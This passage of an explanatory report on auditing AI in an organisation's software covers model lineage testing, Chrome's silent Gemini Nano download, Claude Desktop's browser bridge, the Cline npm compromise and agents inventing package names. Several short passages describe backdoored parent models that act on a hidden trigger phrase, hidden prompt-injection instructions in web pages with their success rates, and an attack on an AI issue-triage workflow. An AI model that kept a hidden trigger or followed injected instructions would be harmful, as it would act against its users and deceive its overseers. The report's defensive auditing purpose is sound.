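An earlier test of another generator supports this for intended use. D'Avino, Nocera and colleagues (2025), in *ALOHA*, ran their own tool on 312 models and found use cases for 77 (24.68%). They drew these models at random from 1,643 with at least 100 downloads and 100 likes, so their sample was probably better documented than the July study's larger one. But at the same rate, about 400 of the 1,643 models would have use cases, and most of those would have had enough downloads for the July study too. If publishers' omissions were the only problem, that study should have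 found at least a few hundred entries for intended use.

D'Avino and colleagues also read the model cards by hand to find out why their tool had left 1,470 entries blank. In 77.62% of cases, the card did not contain the information. In 21.56%, the information was in a section the tool did not search, and in the remaining 0.82%, the publisher had restricted access to the page. Hugging Face offers a template for model cards, but many publishers ignore it. Among the 10,000 most downloaded models, 1,189 had a section called "Usage", while 699 used the template's heading, "Uses". The tool already recognised common alternatives such as "Usage", so the information it overlooked was under less predictable headings.

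The cause also varied by field. Missing dataset entries were usually the publisher's omission, since 194 of the 224 models without one had cards that did not name a dataset anywhere. Missing descriptions were usually extraction failures. Of the 178 models without one, 122 had a description under a heading that the tool did not match. If OWASP's generator has similar weaknesses, the July study's 39% figure for datasets is a fair guide to what publishers disclose, but its 0.22% figure for descriptions is much too low.

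Publishers' habits still make a large difference. In the July study, 49% of the models that had both a linked research paper and a named dataset also had an entry for technical limitations, compared with 7% of the models that had neither. The same generator produced both sets of records, so the gap must come from the pages it read.

OWASP says on its generator's web page that the completeness score evaluates "how well the model is documented". The score also depends on how well the generator reads the documentation, which the project is still working to improve. OWASP's *Evolving AI Transparency* (2025) lists field checks, completeness scoring and automated extraction as areas for improvement. A later version of the generator could therefore give a model a higher score even if the publisher had not changed the documentation.

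The autonomy type field is blank for a different reason. A model's degree of autonomy depends on the program around its weights, so Mini-summary's publisher could not have filled in this field correctly for the housing association. Whoever puts the model into a system has to fill it in.

Anyone who receives an AIBOM with many blanks can check the model card for two or three of the missing facts. If the card includes them, a different generator or an hour of manual work may fill most of the gaps. Otherwise, the publisher is the only one worth asking.

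In the July study, 269 records shared the highest score, 68.7. Many of them described repackaged or compressed copies of well-known models such as Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. None of the fields that Erfan and colleagues counted is for a model's parent, so a copy could get the top score even if its record never named the original.

### How one model descends from another

Training a large language model from scratch can cost millions of dollars, so developers often start from a model that already exists. They do this in four main ways:

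- **Fine-tuning** continues the training of an existing model on new data, which adjusts its weights. The new model has one parent.
- **Merging** combines the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging them. The new model has several parents.
- **Compression** makes a model smaller, either by storing each number less precisely (quantization) or by removing some of the numbers (pruning). The result is meant to behave almost exactly like its parent.
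- **Distillation** trains one model to imitate the answers of another. The two may have no weights in common, and the developer may need only the answers, so even a hosted model can be a parent.

All four create a kind of dependency, but it works differently from a dependency between packages. Text-tidy doesn't work properly without mini-summary, whereas a fine-tuned model keeps working after its parent has disappeared from the internet, and no resolver looks for the parent. If the parent's makers correct a fault, an update won't carry the correction to the fine-tuned model, so somebody has to repeat the fine-tuning from the corrected version.

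Suppose the maintainers of mini-summary made it by fine-tuning an open model called broad-reader on a collection of messages. The association might then inherit several things from broad-reader, a model it has never heard of.

Broad-reader's licence may set conditions for every derived model. Google's Gemma licence, for instance, requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement. Mini-summary copies details from one tenant's message into another's summary, and this fault may also have come from broad-reader, in which case other products have it too. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) gives inherited faults as a main reason for tracing models, because an organisation may need to withdraw, retrain or protect models derived from a faulty one.

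Hidden behaviour is harder to notice. An attacker could train broad-reader to behave normally until a particular phrase appears in its input. The maintainers of mini-summary probably wouldn't have that phrase in their data, so their fine-tuning might leave the behaviour in place and their tests might never trigger it.

Some organisations also restrict where their models may come from. A public body that refuses models from a certain country might approve mini-summary because its maintainers live nearby, without learning that broad-reader came from that country.

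None of this inheritance is certain, except perhaps for the licence. Fine-tuning can remove a fault or preserve it, and a distilled model may pick up only the habits that appeared in the answers its developers used. If someone finds a fault in broad-reader, the association can use its family tree to list the models to test, but must run the tests to learn which are faulty.

### Declared parents on Hugging Face

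Publishers on Hugging Face can name a model's parent in a metadata tag. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used these tags to build family trees from 1.86 million models and found 191,072 declared fine-tuning links. Each fine-tuned model in their trees has one parent, so publishers had tagged about 10% of the models on the site as fine-tuned from another model. They had tagged others as compressed or merged versions of another model.

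The other models are not necessarily original, because the researchers could count only the links that publishers had declared. A fine-tuned model with no tag looks the same as a model trained from scratch. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025), which uses lineage to predict how well language models will perform, has the same ambiguity. Its "Other" category contains both base models and models whose lineage is incomplete or unavailable. An AIBOM should therefore have separate entries for "no parent" and "parent unknown".

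The declared trees can be large and deep, and some had nearly 40 generations. A language model from IBM's Granite series had 146 descendants over five generations, but only 18 were its direct children. A search for models that named the IBM model as their parent would have missed the other 128. Most use is probably closer to the top of the tree, since *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) finds that 7% of downloads go to models two or more steps away from a base model. That is still a substantial share on a site this size, and the immediate parent of each of these models is only one of its ancestors.

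Licences often change between a parent model and its derivative. Laufer and colleagues compared 320,065 pairs of parent and child models and found different licences in 14.98% of them. The changes tended to be from commercial and restrictive licences to permissive ones and those that require derivatives to stay open. Publishers who changed the licence of a Gemma derivative most often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which has Gemma's restrictions on use.

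Many licences allow derivatives under other terms, so some of these changes are legitimate and the 14.98% is not a rate of violations. But a child's licence can be a poor guide to its parent's. If mini-summary has an MIT licence and broad-reader has a licence that forbids commercial use, the association could follow all the terms it can see and still unknowingly break broad-reader's. A proper licence check therefore covers every ancestor.

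Downloads seem to show the opposite trend. *Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that models with open-use licences have lost download share to models whose licences include acceptable-use policies. The two findings can both be true, since one compares parent models with their children and the other tracks downloads over time. Together they suggest that more of the popular models have conditions on their use, and that publishers of derived models tend to drop those conditions.

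A child's model card was also about half as long as its parent's, a drop of roughly 5,000 characters. About 30% of derivative models had cards with wording such as "automatically generated". A short card is no problem if it names the parent and the parent's card is thorough. If it doesn't name the parent, the reader lacks both the details missing from the child's card and the parent's documentation.

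### Inferring a parent from outputs

If a model's record doesn't name its parent, the rest of its metadata is a poor basis for guessing it. Laufer and colleagues found that models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other in metadata more than they resembled the parent. Comparing the models' answers gives better evidence, because a fine-tuned model usually still answers somewhat like its parent.

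To test whether mini-summary comes from broad-reader, the association could use the method that Nikolić and colleagues developed:

1. Write 1,000 short, random prompts whose next word is hard to guess.
2. Send them to mini-summary, to broad-reader and to ten models that are certainly not its ancestors.
3. Record the first token (a word or part of a word) that each model produces.
4. Count how often broad-reader and each of the ten control models match mini-summary.
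5. Use a statistical test to check that broad-reader matches more often than every control, with a correction for making ten comparisons.

If broad-reader matched on 420 prompts and the closest control on 310, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. If the numbers were 330 and 310, the test would not identify broad-reader as the parent.

The researchers tried this on two collections with more than 600 models between them. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90% to 95% of the parents the test named were correct (its precision), and it found the parent for 80% to 90% of the derived models (its recall). All the models had at most 4 billion parameters, so these figures may not hold for the largest models available.

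More prompts did not always help. In the larger and more varied collection, going from 500 prompts to 2,000 raised recall from 56% to 77% but lowered precision from 95% to 92%. With enough prompts, the test can detect very small similarities. A gap of two percentage points, like the one between 330 and 310, is not significant with 1,000 prompts but would be highly significant with 30,000. The test can then rule out chance as the cause of the similarity, but the two models might still be similar only because they learned from similar data.

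The choice of control models matters even more. With only four controls, picked at random, precision fell to 55% in the collection of general-purpose models and to less than 10% in the varied one. Two medical models may match often simply because both are medical, and if all the controls are general models, the test can mistake this for descent. Heavy retraining causes the opposite error by removing so much similarity that the test misses a real parent.

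*Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) repeated the output test on 176 models from 16 families. The test found 146 of the 160 true relationships (91.25%) and raised one false alarm among 2,400 unrelated pairs, which gives a precision of 99.32%. That precision depends on how many unrelated models someone checks. At the same rate, comparing one model with 24,000 unrelated models would produce about ten false alarms.

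The output test also works for hosted models, as long as the tester can send them prompts. *Stemma* (2026) describes another method for such models, which needs the suspected parent's probabilities for each possible next token but only ordinary text from the model being tested. Both methods assume that nobody has altered the tested model's answers to avoid detection, though a company with a strong reason to hide a parent may do so.

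### Finding the direction from weights

If mini-summary and broad-reader give similar answers, either could be the parent, or both could descend from a third model. Release dates help, but a company may publish a parent after its child, or not at all. Li and colleagues work out the direction of descent by comparing the weights of three models from the same family.

The method treats a model's weights as the coordinates of a point. Suppose each model had only two weights. The parent is at (0, 0), and two developers fine-tune it for different purposes, producing one child at (1, 0) and another at (0, 1). From the parent, the directions to the two children are at right angles. From the first child, the directions to the parent and the other child are only 45 degrees apart, because moving to either one involves undoing the first child's fine-tuning.

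Real models have millions or billions of weights, but the same pattern appears. The researchers use the cosine of the angle between two directions to measure how closely they agree, with 0 for a right angle and 1 for the same direction. The average cosine was 0.02 when measured from a parent and 0.55 when measured from a child. Of two models, they take the one with the lower value to be the parent.

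This rule picked the right parent in 95.3% of 1,542 comparisons. Averaging the results over all the other models in the family raised accuracy to 99.4%. The errors came from cases where the rule's geometric assumption doesn't hold. For example, if two developers fine-tune a model on similar data, both children may move in nearly the same direction. The rule can also fail if the child has changed much less than the third model. Of the 73 errors, 34 came from one family of very small models, SmolLM2-135M.

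The method is weaker at the earlier step of deciding whether two models are parent and child or siblings. Its balanced accuracy at that step was 82.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. It also needs the weights, a third model from the same family, and models whose weights line up with one another. It worked almost as well when the weights were reduced to 8-bit precision. When the researchers merged two models from the same family, the method usually placed the merged model below the pair's common ancestor, but it could not identify the pair. Li and colleagues did not test the method against deliberate tampering.

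This method may miss a distilled model's link to its teacher. If the developers started with fresh weights, there is no path to measure from the teacher's weights to the student's. The output test might still show a resemblance, but it could not easily distinguish distillation from training on similar data.

Both approaches may also be less accurate than reported on undeclared models, which are the ones people most need to test. Li and colleagues took their correct answers from what publishers had declared on Hugging Face, and publishers who declare a parent have no reason to disguise it. Nikolić and colleagues also used public Hugging Face models, with less verification for the larger of their two collections.

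### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

In March 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, released a coding model called Composer 2. According to OnMSFT, Cursor promoted the model's "frontier-level coding intelligence" in its announcement but did not mention that it had started from someone else's model. Soon afterwards an X user posting under the name Fynn pointed to code that appeared to identify the underlying model as Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

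Cursor confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, a model with openly available weights, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, said that only about a quarter of the computing power used for the final model had gone into the base, and that the rest had gone into Cursor's own training. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) gives the figure as a quarter of the pretraining, a narrower measure because it leaves out later stages of training.

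On either measure, Cursor had done a great deal of work on the model, and Robinson's answer is a fair reply to anyone who thought Composer 2 was Kimi under another name. But Cursor began with Kimi's weights, so a customer checking for inherited faults or licence terms would have needed to know about Kimi, whatever Kimi's share of the computing power.

An organisation with a rule against Chinese models could likewise have approved Composer 2 as an American company's product. The concern would be how the model behaves, since using Kimi's weights does not in itself send customers' code to Moonshot; the code goes to whoever runs the servers.

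Someone made the discovery by noticing a name, without needing a statistical test. Customers could not have compared the weights, because they used Composer 2 as a hosted model. They could have tried comparing its answers with Kimi's, but Nikolić and colleagues expect their test to miss a parent after long further training. If Cursor had removed the name, its customers might have had to wait for the company to tell them.

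Cursor has since been more open. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Cursor described in a paper how it trained Composer 2, starting from Kimi's weights, and it used the same method for Composer 2.5. A customer can now list Kimi K2.5 as an ancestor of both models, but would still have to enter "unknown" for Composer 2.5's training data, because Cursor has not disclosed the data it added.

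## Auditing AI that vendors switch on by default

AI that a vendor adds to an already approved product often escapes procurement review. Google's Chrome browser updates itself, so the housing association could receive a new AI feature without buying or installing anything.

An update can include the AI in the new program files. A vendor can also ship the code switched off and turn it on later through settings the program fetches from the vendor's servers. Or the program can download something extra, such as a model, after the update. Two computers with the same browser version may therefore differ in the AI they contain, and an inventory of version numbers won't show the difference. Chrome's download of a language model in spring 2026 is the best-documented example.

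### What Hanff recorded in Chrome

Alexander Hanff, a computer scientist who writes the blog That Privacy Guy, found the download by accident. On 23 April 2026 he created a new Chrome profile on a Mac for an automated privacy audit of 100 websites. A program opened each site and waited five minutes with no keyboard or mouse input. During a clean-up on 29 April, Hanff found a 4 GB file called weights.bin in the profile. It held the weights of Gemini Nano, Google's small language model that runs on users' devices.

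That Privacy Guy's *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device* reconstructs the download from a macOS log of file changes. At 16:38:54 on 24 April, Chrome created a folder called OptGuideOnDeviceModel. Eight minutes later it unpacked the model alongside a routine security update, and at 16:53:22 it moved the weights to their final location. Chrome's own records for the profile listed the same model version and the computer's graphics memory, which Chrome had measured to decide whether the machine could run the model.

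The test shows that the file arrived without anyone asking for it, but not what started the download. According to Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025), the first download begins when an application calls one of the browser's built-in AI functions. In a new profile with scam detection on, even checking whether the model is available can start it. Hanff's program opened popular websites in a new profile, so one of them may have triggered the download. But the profile also had the OnDeviceModelBackgroundDownload setting switched on, which suggests that Chrome could fetch the model by itself. Repeating the test in another new profile with only a blank page open would have helped to settle this.

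Hanff also found that one rollout setting controlled both the download and the menu for turning it off. The two may have arrived together, so this doesn't quite support his conclusion that the installation began before users had any way to refuse. Even if they did arrive together, a user would have had only minutes to find the menu.

Hanff relied on reports from Windows users for the claim that the file returns after deletion. A journalist then tested this on a Mac for Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges*, and the file came back several minutes after it was deleted. The file appeared on the journalist's own laptop shortly after an update to Chrome 148, but a colleague's laptop did not have it. Media Bias Fact Check's *Did Google Chrome silently install a 4GB AI model on users’ devices?* rated the claim "mostly true", partly because only some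 desktop computers received the model.

### What the local model does

Chrome uses Gemini Nano to detect scams and to power "Help me write", which drafts text in web forms. Hanff also lists page summaries, smart paste and tab-grouping suggestions. The "AI Mode" button in the address bar, the browser's most visible AI feature, sends queries to Google's servers instead of using the local model. Malwarebytes, a security company, warns that people who see a local model on their computer may reasonably assume their data stays there. An auditor who finds weights.bin would still have to watch network traffic to learn where a question typed into the browser goes.

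That Privacy Guy compared two versions of the settings page and found that Google had also removed the words "without sending your data to Google servers" from its description of the local model. Hanff suggests that either the promise was false, Google was about to start sending data, or its lawyers no longer wanted to defend the wording. The edit alone cannot show which is right, and somebody may simply have shortened the text. A recording of network traffic while the local features were in use would be better evidence.

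Chrome 148, which Google released on 5 May 2026, also lets any web page send instructions to Gemini Nano. Shopifreaks' *Google ships Chrome Prompt API embedding Gemini Nano despite formal opposition* (2026) reports that Mozilla, Microsoft, Apple's browser engineers and a technical group at the web standards body W3C had objected to the feature. *The Browser Is Now an AI Runtime*, from the security vendor TrendAI, reports that any site with an encrypted connection can run the installed model without asking the user, and that Chrome does not show when the model is in use or limit how often a site can use it.

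In October, Hanff (2026) reported that about 30 of 100 leading English-language sites were using Chrome's AI functions for advertising, fingerprinting (recognising a device by its combination of technical traits), or both. A researcher can record that a site calls these functions but usually has to infer why, so the purposes are less certain than the calls. An organisation that accepted the model in April for scam detection would still have needed to review it again in May, because by then any website could call the same file.

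### Google's answer and the ways to remove the model

Google replied on 6 May in a statement that appears in Android Authority's *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy* (2026). It said that it had offered Gemini Nano in Chrome since 2024 and that the model supported scam detection and tools for developers without sending users' data to the cloud. It also said that Chrome would uninstall the model if a device ran low on resources, and that in February it had begun to roll out a setting that removes the model and prevents further downloads.

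Hanff had written that home users could stop the download only by changing experimental settings, using tools meant for companies or uninstalling Chrome. Engadget found the new switch under "System" in Chrome's settings and pointed out that Hanff had missed it. But the Android Authority reporter looked for it on a Mac that day and couldn't find it. In a staged rollout, a feature can be available "since February" and still be missing from some computers in May.

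BGR's *Google Chrome Just Silently Installed A 4GB AI Model On Your Device* describes another method, which uses Chrome's page of experimental flags. The available controls differ in how long their effects last:

| Action | Result | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the file | Frees the disk space | Chrome may download the model again within minutes |
| Turn off on-device AI in settings | Removes the model and stops downloads, according to Google | Some computers lacked the switch in May 2026 |
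| Disable the experimental flag | Worked in BGR's tests on Windows 10 and 11 | The user must also delete the file |
| Disable the feature by company policy | Chrome deletes the model | Requires an administrator who manages the browser |
| Run low on disk space | Chrome deletes the model | An application can trigger a new download |

Chrome seems to restore the model more readily after a user deletes it than after Chrome removes it. Google says that after Chrome removes the model, it waits for an application to request it before downloading it again. When users delete the file by hand, Chrome may still list the computer as eligible, which is how Hanff explains the file's return.

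### The legal and environmental claims

Hanff's measurements come from one Mac, but his legal argument applies to all of Europe. The EU's ePrivacy Directive requires consent before a company stores information on someone's device, unless the storage is strictly necessary for a service the user explicitly requested. Hanff argues that Chrome works without the model and that nobody requested a service that needs it. He also alleges that Google breached the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, by not telling users plainly what it was doing and by downloading the model in case they wanted it later.

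Much depends on what counts as the requested service. Google could argue that people who choose a browser expect it to protect them from scams, and that the model is part of that protection. That argument is much weaker for a tool that helps write e-mails. Tom's Hardware's *Google Chrome 'silently' downloads 4GB AI model to your device without permission* noted in May that no court had tested the claims, and there still seems to be no public ruling on the Chrome download.

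The environmental estimate assumes that sending one gigabyte uses 0.06 kilowatt-hours of electricity and that each kilowatt-hour emits 0.25 kg of carbon dioxide. One 4 GB download would therefore emit 0.06 kg, about as much as driving an average new European car for half a kilometre. Google does not publish how many devices received the model, so Hanff assumed between 100 million and one billion, which gives a total of 6,000 to 60,000 tonnes.

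Tom's Hardware calls the assumptions "possibly dubious". Assuming a fixed amount of energy per gigabyte gives only a rough estimate of the effect of one extra download, because network equipment uses much of its electricity whether or not anyone is sending data. Hanff also wrongly equates 6,000 tonnes with the yearly emissions of 1,300 cars. At the 1.3 tonnes per car in his notes, it would be about 4,600 cars. For many users the download itself is a more immediate problem, since 4 GB can be a month's allowance on a limited data plan.

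### Claude Desktop's browser bridge

Two weeks before the Chrome report, Hanff had found a smaller but potentially more consequential file from Anthropic in the folder of Brave, another company's browser. He had earlier installed Claude Desktop, Anthropic's application for Macs. That Privacy Guy's *Anthropic silently installed a spyware bridge on my machine* identifies the file as a Native Messaging manifest, which tells a browser which program on the computer an extension may start. This one allowed three extensions, none of which Hanff had installed, to start a helper program inside Claude Desktop.

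On a second Mac, Hanff found identical files for seven browsers. He writes that four of the browsers were not installed, but his list of applications includes only Chrome and Brave, so the number should be five. Claude Desktop's logs recorded 31 completed installations of the files. Hanff concludes that the application rewrites the files every time it starts, so they would return after being deleted.

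The bridge does nothing until one of the three extensions calls it. According to Anthropic's documentation, as Hanff quotes it, Claude can use sites where the user is already logged in, read pages and fill in forms once the extension is installed. Authority to act is one of the four states that an inventory should distinguish, and here part of it was in place before the software that could use it.

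Hanff calls the bridge dormant spyware. Malwarebytes (2026) considers that unfair, because Native Messaging is a standard browser mechanism, but agrees that the file gives attackers more to target. One risk is prompt injection, in which a web page contains hidden instructions for the AI. Hanff cites Anthropic's figure that 23.6% of such attacks succeed, but that was without defences. With the defences Anthropic had in place, the figure was 11.2%.

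Anthropic had made no public comment when eWeek's *Claude Desktop’s Silent Browser Link Sparks Privacy Concerns* appeared, although others had already confirmed the behaviour. Hanff complained to Malta's data protection regulator on 27 April, according to That Privacy Guy. The regulator did not settle whether the installation was lawful. It passed the GDPR part of the complaint to Ireland, where Anthropic has its European company, and declined the ePrivacy part because Anthropic is not established in Malta. That Privacy Guy reports the refusal in a post that disputes this reading of the law.

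### Copilot and Gemini in office software

Similarly, in autumn 2025 Microsoft began automatically installing its AI app, Microsoft 365 Copilot, on Windows computers that already had desktop programs such as Word and Excel. It exempted customers in the European Economic Area. Elsewhere, administrators could prevent the installation through a setting in the Microsoft 365 Apps admin centre, if they knew about it in time.

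Microsoft added Copilot to its Personal and Family subscriptions in Australia in October 2024 and raised the yearly price of the Personal plan from A$109 to A$159. A year later the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission sued, alleging that Microsoft had misled about 2.7 million customers. Microsoft had told them to accept the increase or cancel, without mentioning a "Classic" plan that had no Copilot and kept the old price. Customers saw that plan only once they had started to cancel. Microsoft apologised in November 2025 and offered refunds to people who switched. The case was about what Microsoft told its customers, so it would not settle whether a vendor may add a model without asking.

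In January 2025, Google added Gemini, previously a paid extra, to its Workspace business subscriptions and raised their prices. A search of employees' computers might have found nothing new, but the finance department could have noticed the change on the next invoice.

Most people probably leave AI features on if the vendor switched them on by default. In a 2019 meta-analysis of 58 studies, Jachimowicz and colleagues found that people were much more likely to end up with an option if it was the default, with an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations. The studies covered choices in areas such as health and the environment, and the effect varied widely. An enabled feature is therefore weak evidence that anybody wanted it, though there seems to be no comparable measurement for AI features in browsers or office software.

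### Auditing an update

The housing association could audit a Chrome update with two clean computers, both similar to the ones its staff use:

1. Read the release notes and the list of policies that administrators can set. A new policy for turning off a feature can reveal that the feature is coming.
2. Record each computer's files, applications, extensions, running processes and settings. Then update one computer and leave the other on the old version.
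3. Leave both browsers open on a blank page for a day while recording network traffic, and compare the two records.
4. Visit the websites that staff normally use, then try each AI feature separately and note which servers the browser contacts.
5. Turn the features off, delete any model files and restart the computer. Check again after an hour, after the next update and after a month.

The blank page in step 3 separates what the vendor delivers unprompted from what a website triggers, which Hanff's test could not do. The comparison should cover the whole disk, not just the product's own folders, because Claude Desktop wrote its files into other companies' browsers. A search for large files would also have missed them because, according to Hanff, each is about 350 bytes.

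The test computers need realistic hardware. Black Dot Research's *Is Google Chrome downloading an AI model onto devices without user consent?* reported in May that Chrome doesn't download the model on machines with less than 22 GB of free storage. Kerns's *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants to install local AI* (2026) reported that Google's help page put the requirement at about 20 GB by August. Many testers use small virtual machines because they are quick to reset. A virtual machine with 15 GB free would not receive the model, and the tester might report that the update contained no AI.

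A vendor may release a feature in stages, so even a suitable computer may not have it yet, as may have been the case with Engadget's colleague. The association should therefore also check a sample of staff computers and repeat the check later.

Keeping Chrome at one version would not necessarily keep the model the same. Chrome checks for model updates whenever it starts, downloads a complete new model in the background and switches to it without interrupting the user. Hanff was describing version 147 of the browser, but the model in his profile had its own version number, 2025.8.8.1141, so an inventory needs both numbers. Web pages can't read the model's version, but a person can find it on an internal Chrome page, `chrome://on-device-internals`.

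An auditor checking that a feature stays off should look for its effects as well as check its switch. Vendors move and rename settings, as Google did when it gave on-device AI its own section. A later update may also add a second feature with a separate switch that is on by default. A report that the old switch is still off would then be accurate but miss the new feature. For Chrome, the auditor should also check whether weights.bin is absent and whether the browser has started to contact new servers.

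Clean computers are less useful for a cloud service such as Frontcounter, the association's help-desk product. Its administrator could instead save a copy of the settings each week and compare it with the last one. If staff already send weekly test tickets to detect a changed model, they can look for new buttons at the same time. A change that isn't visible to users or administrators might still go unnoticed, so the contract should require the vendor to give notice before it turns on AI that handles tenants' data.

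A small organisation can't do all this for every product it uses. It makes sense to start with software that handles personal data or can act for staff, and a browser does both. For other products, reading the release notes and comparing saved settings may be enough.

### The case for defaults and the case for asking first

Scam detection is the best reason for installing a model by default. The people who most need it may be among the least likely to look for a setting, so an optional feature could miss them. A local model can also examine a page without sending its contents to Google, which is why another Android Authority article argues that the file protects privacy. Google's statement doesn't give the number of scams the model catches, so it is hard to judge what users would lose if Chrome asked before installing it.

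Hanff proposes that Chrome ask before the download, or delay it until someone first uses an AI feature. Delaying works well for "Help me write", because a person who clicks the button has asked for help. It works less well for scam detection, which runs in the background without a click. Chrome would have to ask in advance, and some people would close the prompt without reading it.

Hackaday (2026) makes a different objection, that users can use the model only for what Google allows. It would prefer local models to work like other applications, which people choose and install themselves. Under Web Models API's browser proposal, *Models belong in every browser*, each website would request a particular model and the browser would ask the user for permission. Sites could share one copy of the weights, and users could withdraw any site's permission. This would give people more control, though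 permission requests from every site could become as tiresome as cookie banners.

Chrome can apply different rules to different uses of the model. Installing it by default for scam detection is defensible if Chrome tells users about the download, avoids downloading it over limited data connections and offers a working off switch from the first day. Writing tools can wait until the user clicks on them, and websites should need permission to use the model, because a user who accepts protection from scams has not agreed to let advertisers run it. If someone deletes the file, Chrome could ask once whether they want to lose scam detection and then leave it deleted.

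## Controlling programs that install agents, and agents that install programs

Google chose to put Gemini Nano into Chrome, so people who objected knew whom to ask. An update can also deliver AI that the product's makers never chose. In February 2026, an outsider used a release of the coding agent Cline to install a second agent, OpenClaw, on developers' machines. Agents also install software, so a developer who approves one agent may end up with packages, skills and MCP servers that the agent alone chose.

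### The Cline release of 17 February 2026

Developers can use Cline inside an editor or as a command-line program from npm. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone with a stolen publishing token (a credential for releasing new versions) published version 2.3.0 of the command-line program. According to OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, the attacker changed one file, adding an install script that made npm install the latest OpenClaw for the whole machine. Cline's maintainers released a clean version, 2.4.0, at 11:23 and marked 2.3.0 as deprecated at 11:30, just over eight hours after it appeared. The attack did not affect the editor extensions.

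The security company StepSecurity put the downloads at roughly 4,000, The Hacker News reported. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) uses the same figure for compromised machines, but as with LiteLLM, the number of downloads is not the number of victims. Microsoft saw only a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

A malware scanner had little to flag because Cline's own program was byte for byte identical to the previous release, and OpenClaw is a legitimate open-source project with many willing users. Only the command connecting them was suspicious. OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026) classes the Cline release as malicious code and describes OpenClaw as non-malicious, and both labels are reasonable. But both database entries date from 19 February. By then many developers had probably updated Cline, and a scanner searching their machines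 for version 2.3.0 would have found nothing.

Updating Cline through npm did not remove OpenClaw, because the script had installed it as a separate program and Cline's metadata did not list it as a dependency. An SBOM generated from Cline's declared dependencies would have omitted it. GitLab's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) recommends only upgrading to 2.4.0 or above. A developer who followed that advice would have had a clean copy of Cline but still had an agent they had never asked for. OSV also advises checking for OpenClaw and uninstalling it if nobody wanted it.

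npm shows a warning for a deprecated release but still lets people install it. The files were still available when Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* appeared. A build script that specified exactly version 2.3.0 could therefore have kept installing OpenClaw after the eight hours ended.

On 1 January a security researcher reported that Cline's AI workflow for sorting GitHub issues was vulnerable, but Cline did not act until the researcher went public on 9 February. It then started replacing its credentials within half an hour. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) explains that someone deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. The maintainers checked an npm page that showed no active tokens, but that page did not cover the exposed token. The attacker used the exposed token eight days later. LiteLLM's compromise in October also began with a key that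 the company had failed to revoke.

### Installed is not the same as running

OpenClaw runs on a user's own computer and calls a language model to decide what to do. It can run commands, work with files and take instructions through messaging apps. LWN's item says it has "full system access". Gooding's *Cline CLI npm Package Compromised via Suspected Cache Poisoning Attack* describes that access and OpenClaw's links to messaging platforms as a security risk.

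In most cases, the Cline release left the OpenClaw agent on disk and ready to start, but not running and with no accounts connected to it. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs rated the impact as low partly because the installation did not start the gateway, a background process that OpenClaw depends on. Someone would still have had to set OpenClaw up and give it a model to use.

BeyondMachines' *Cline CLI Supply Chain Attack* calls OpenClaw a backdoor, which is too strong a term for a program that nobody had started. Another program on the same computer could have started it later, but a hostile program that can run commands on a developer's machine could install OpenClaw, or something worse, without Cline's help. The low rating describes the damage fairly, but it makes Cline's release process look better than it was, because the attacker could have put any command in that script.

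For developers who already used OpenClaw, the script would have replaced their copy with the newest version. An inventory listing only program names would have been the same before and after, and those who followed the advisory's instructions to uninstall OpenClaw would have removed a program they wanted.

If a developer at the housing association had installed Cline 2.3.0 that day, npm's list of packages installed for the whole machine would show OpenClaw and its version. The list of running processes and the programs set to start at login would show whether it was active. OpenClaw's settings would show which messaging accounts and model supplier someone had connected. It makes sense to record all this before uninstalling anything, because stopping an agent can destroy evidence of what it was doing.

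The association could also have noticed OpenClaw by comparing the agents on each developer's machine with a list of those it permits. This comparison can catch an unapproved agent that a malware scan misses, but it can miss a harmful release that uses an approved agent's name. In October 2026, Socket's *Cursor Removes Malicious Claude Code 2.1.313 Extension From Its Marketplace* (2026) reported such a release under the name of a well-known agent. If the association had approved Claude Code, a check of names alone would have accepted the release. The association would have needed the version number or a checksum to detect the problem.

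### Package names that models invent

Coding agents add dependencies as they work. If a developer asks for a way to export repair appointments to a calendar, an agent may write code that imports a package, install the package and test the result. The package name may come from the agent's training or from a web page, and it may be wrong.

A wrong package name usually does no harm, because the registry has no such package, the installation fails and the agent tries something else. But if an attacker has already registered the name, the installation succeeds, and an agent that first checks whether the package exists will find that it does.

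*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025) measured how often models invent package names. The researchers gave 16 models programming tasks in Python and JavaScript and collected 576,000 code samples. Of the roughly 2.23 million package names in these samples, 19.7% did not exist. The rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open models. When the researchers repeated prompts that had produced an invented name, 43% of the names came back in all ten attempts. An attacker could therefore have found names to register by running the same prompts.

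The 19.7% is a share of package names, so it doesn't mean that one program in five contained an invented package. It is also out of date, because the models came from 2023 and 2024 and couldn't look anything up while writing code. Current agents can search a registry and read error messages.

DepScope, a vendor's list of names that agents get wrong, shows that the problem persists. In April 2026 it recorded `react-hooks-essential` at least six times across Claude Code, Cursor, Copilot and Aider, and `pandas-easy-pivot` six times across six agents. Some entries are milder mistakes, such as asking for `postgresql` when the installer needs a version in the name. The list doesn't include how often agents got names right, so it can't be used to calculate an error rate, and there seems to be no public figure for current agents comparable to the 19.7%. It is still a bad sign that different agents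 make the same mistake, because whoever registers the wrong name could catch users of several products.

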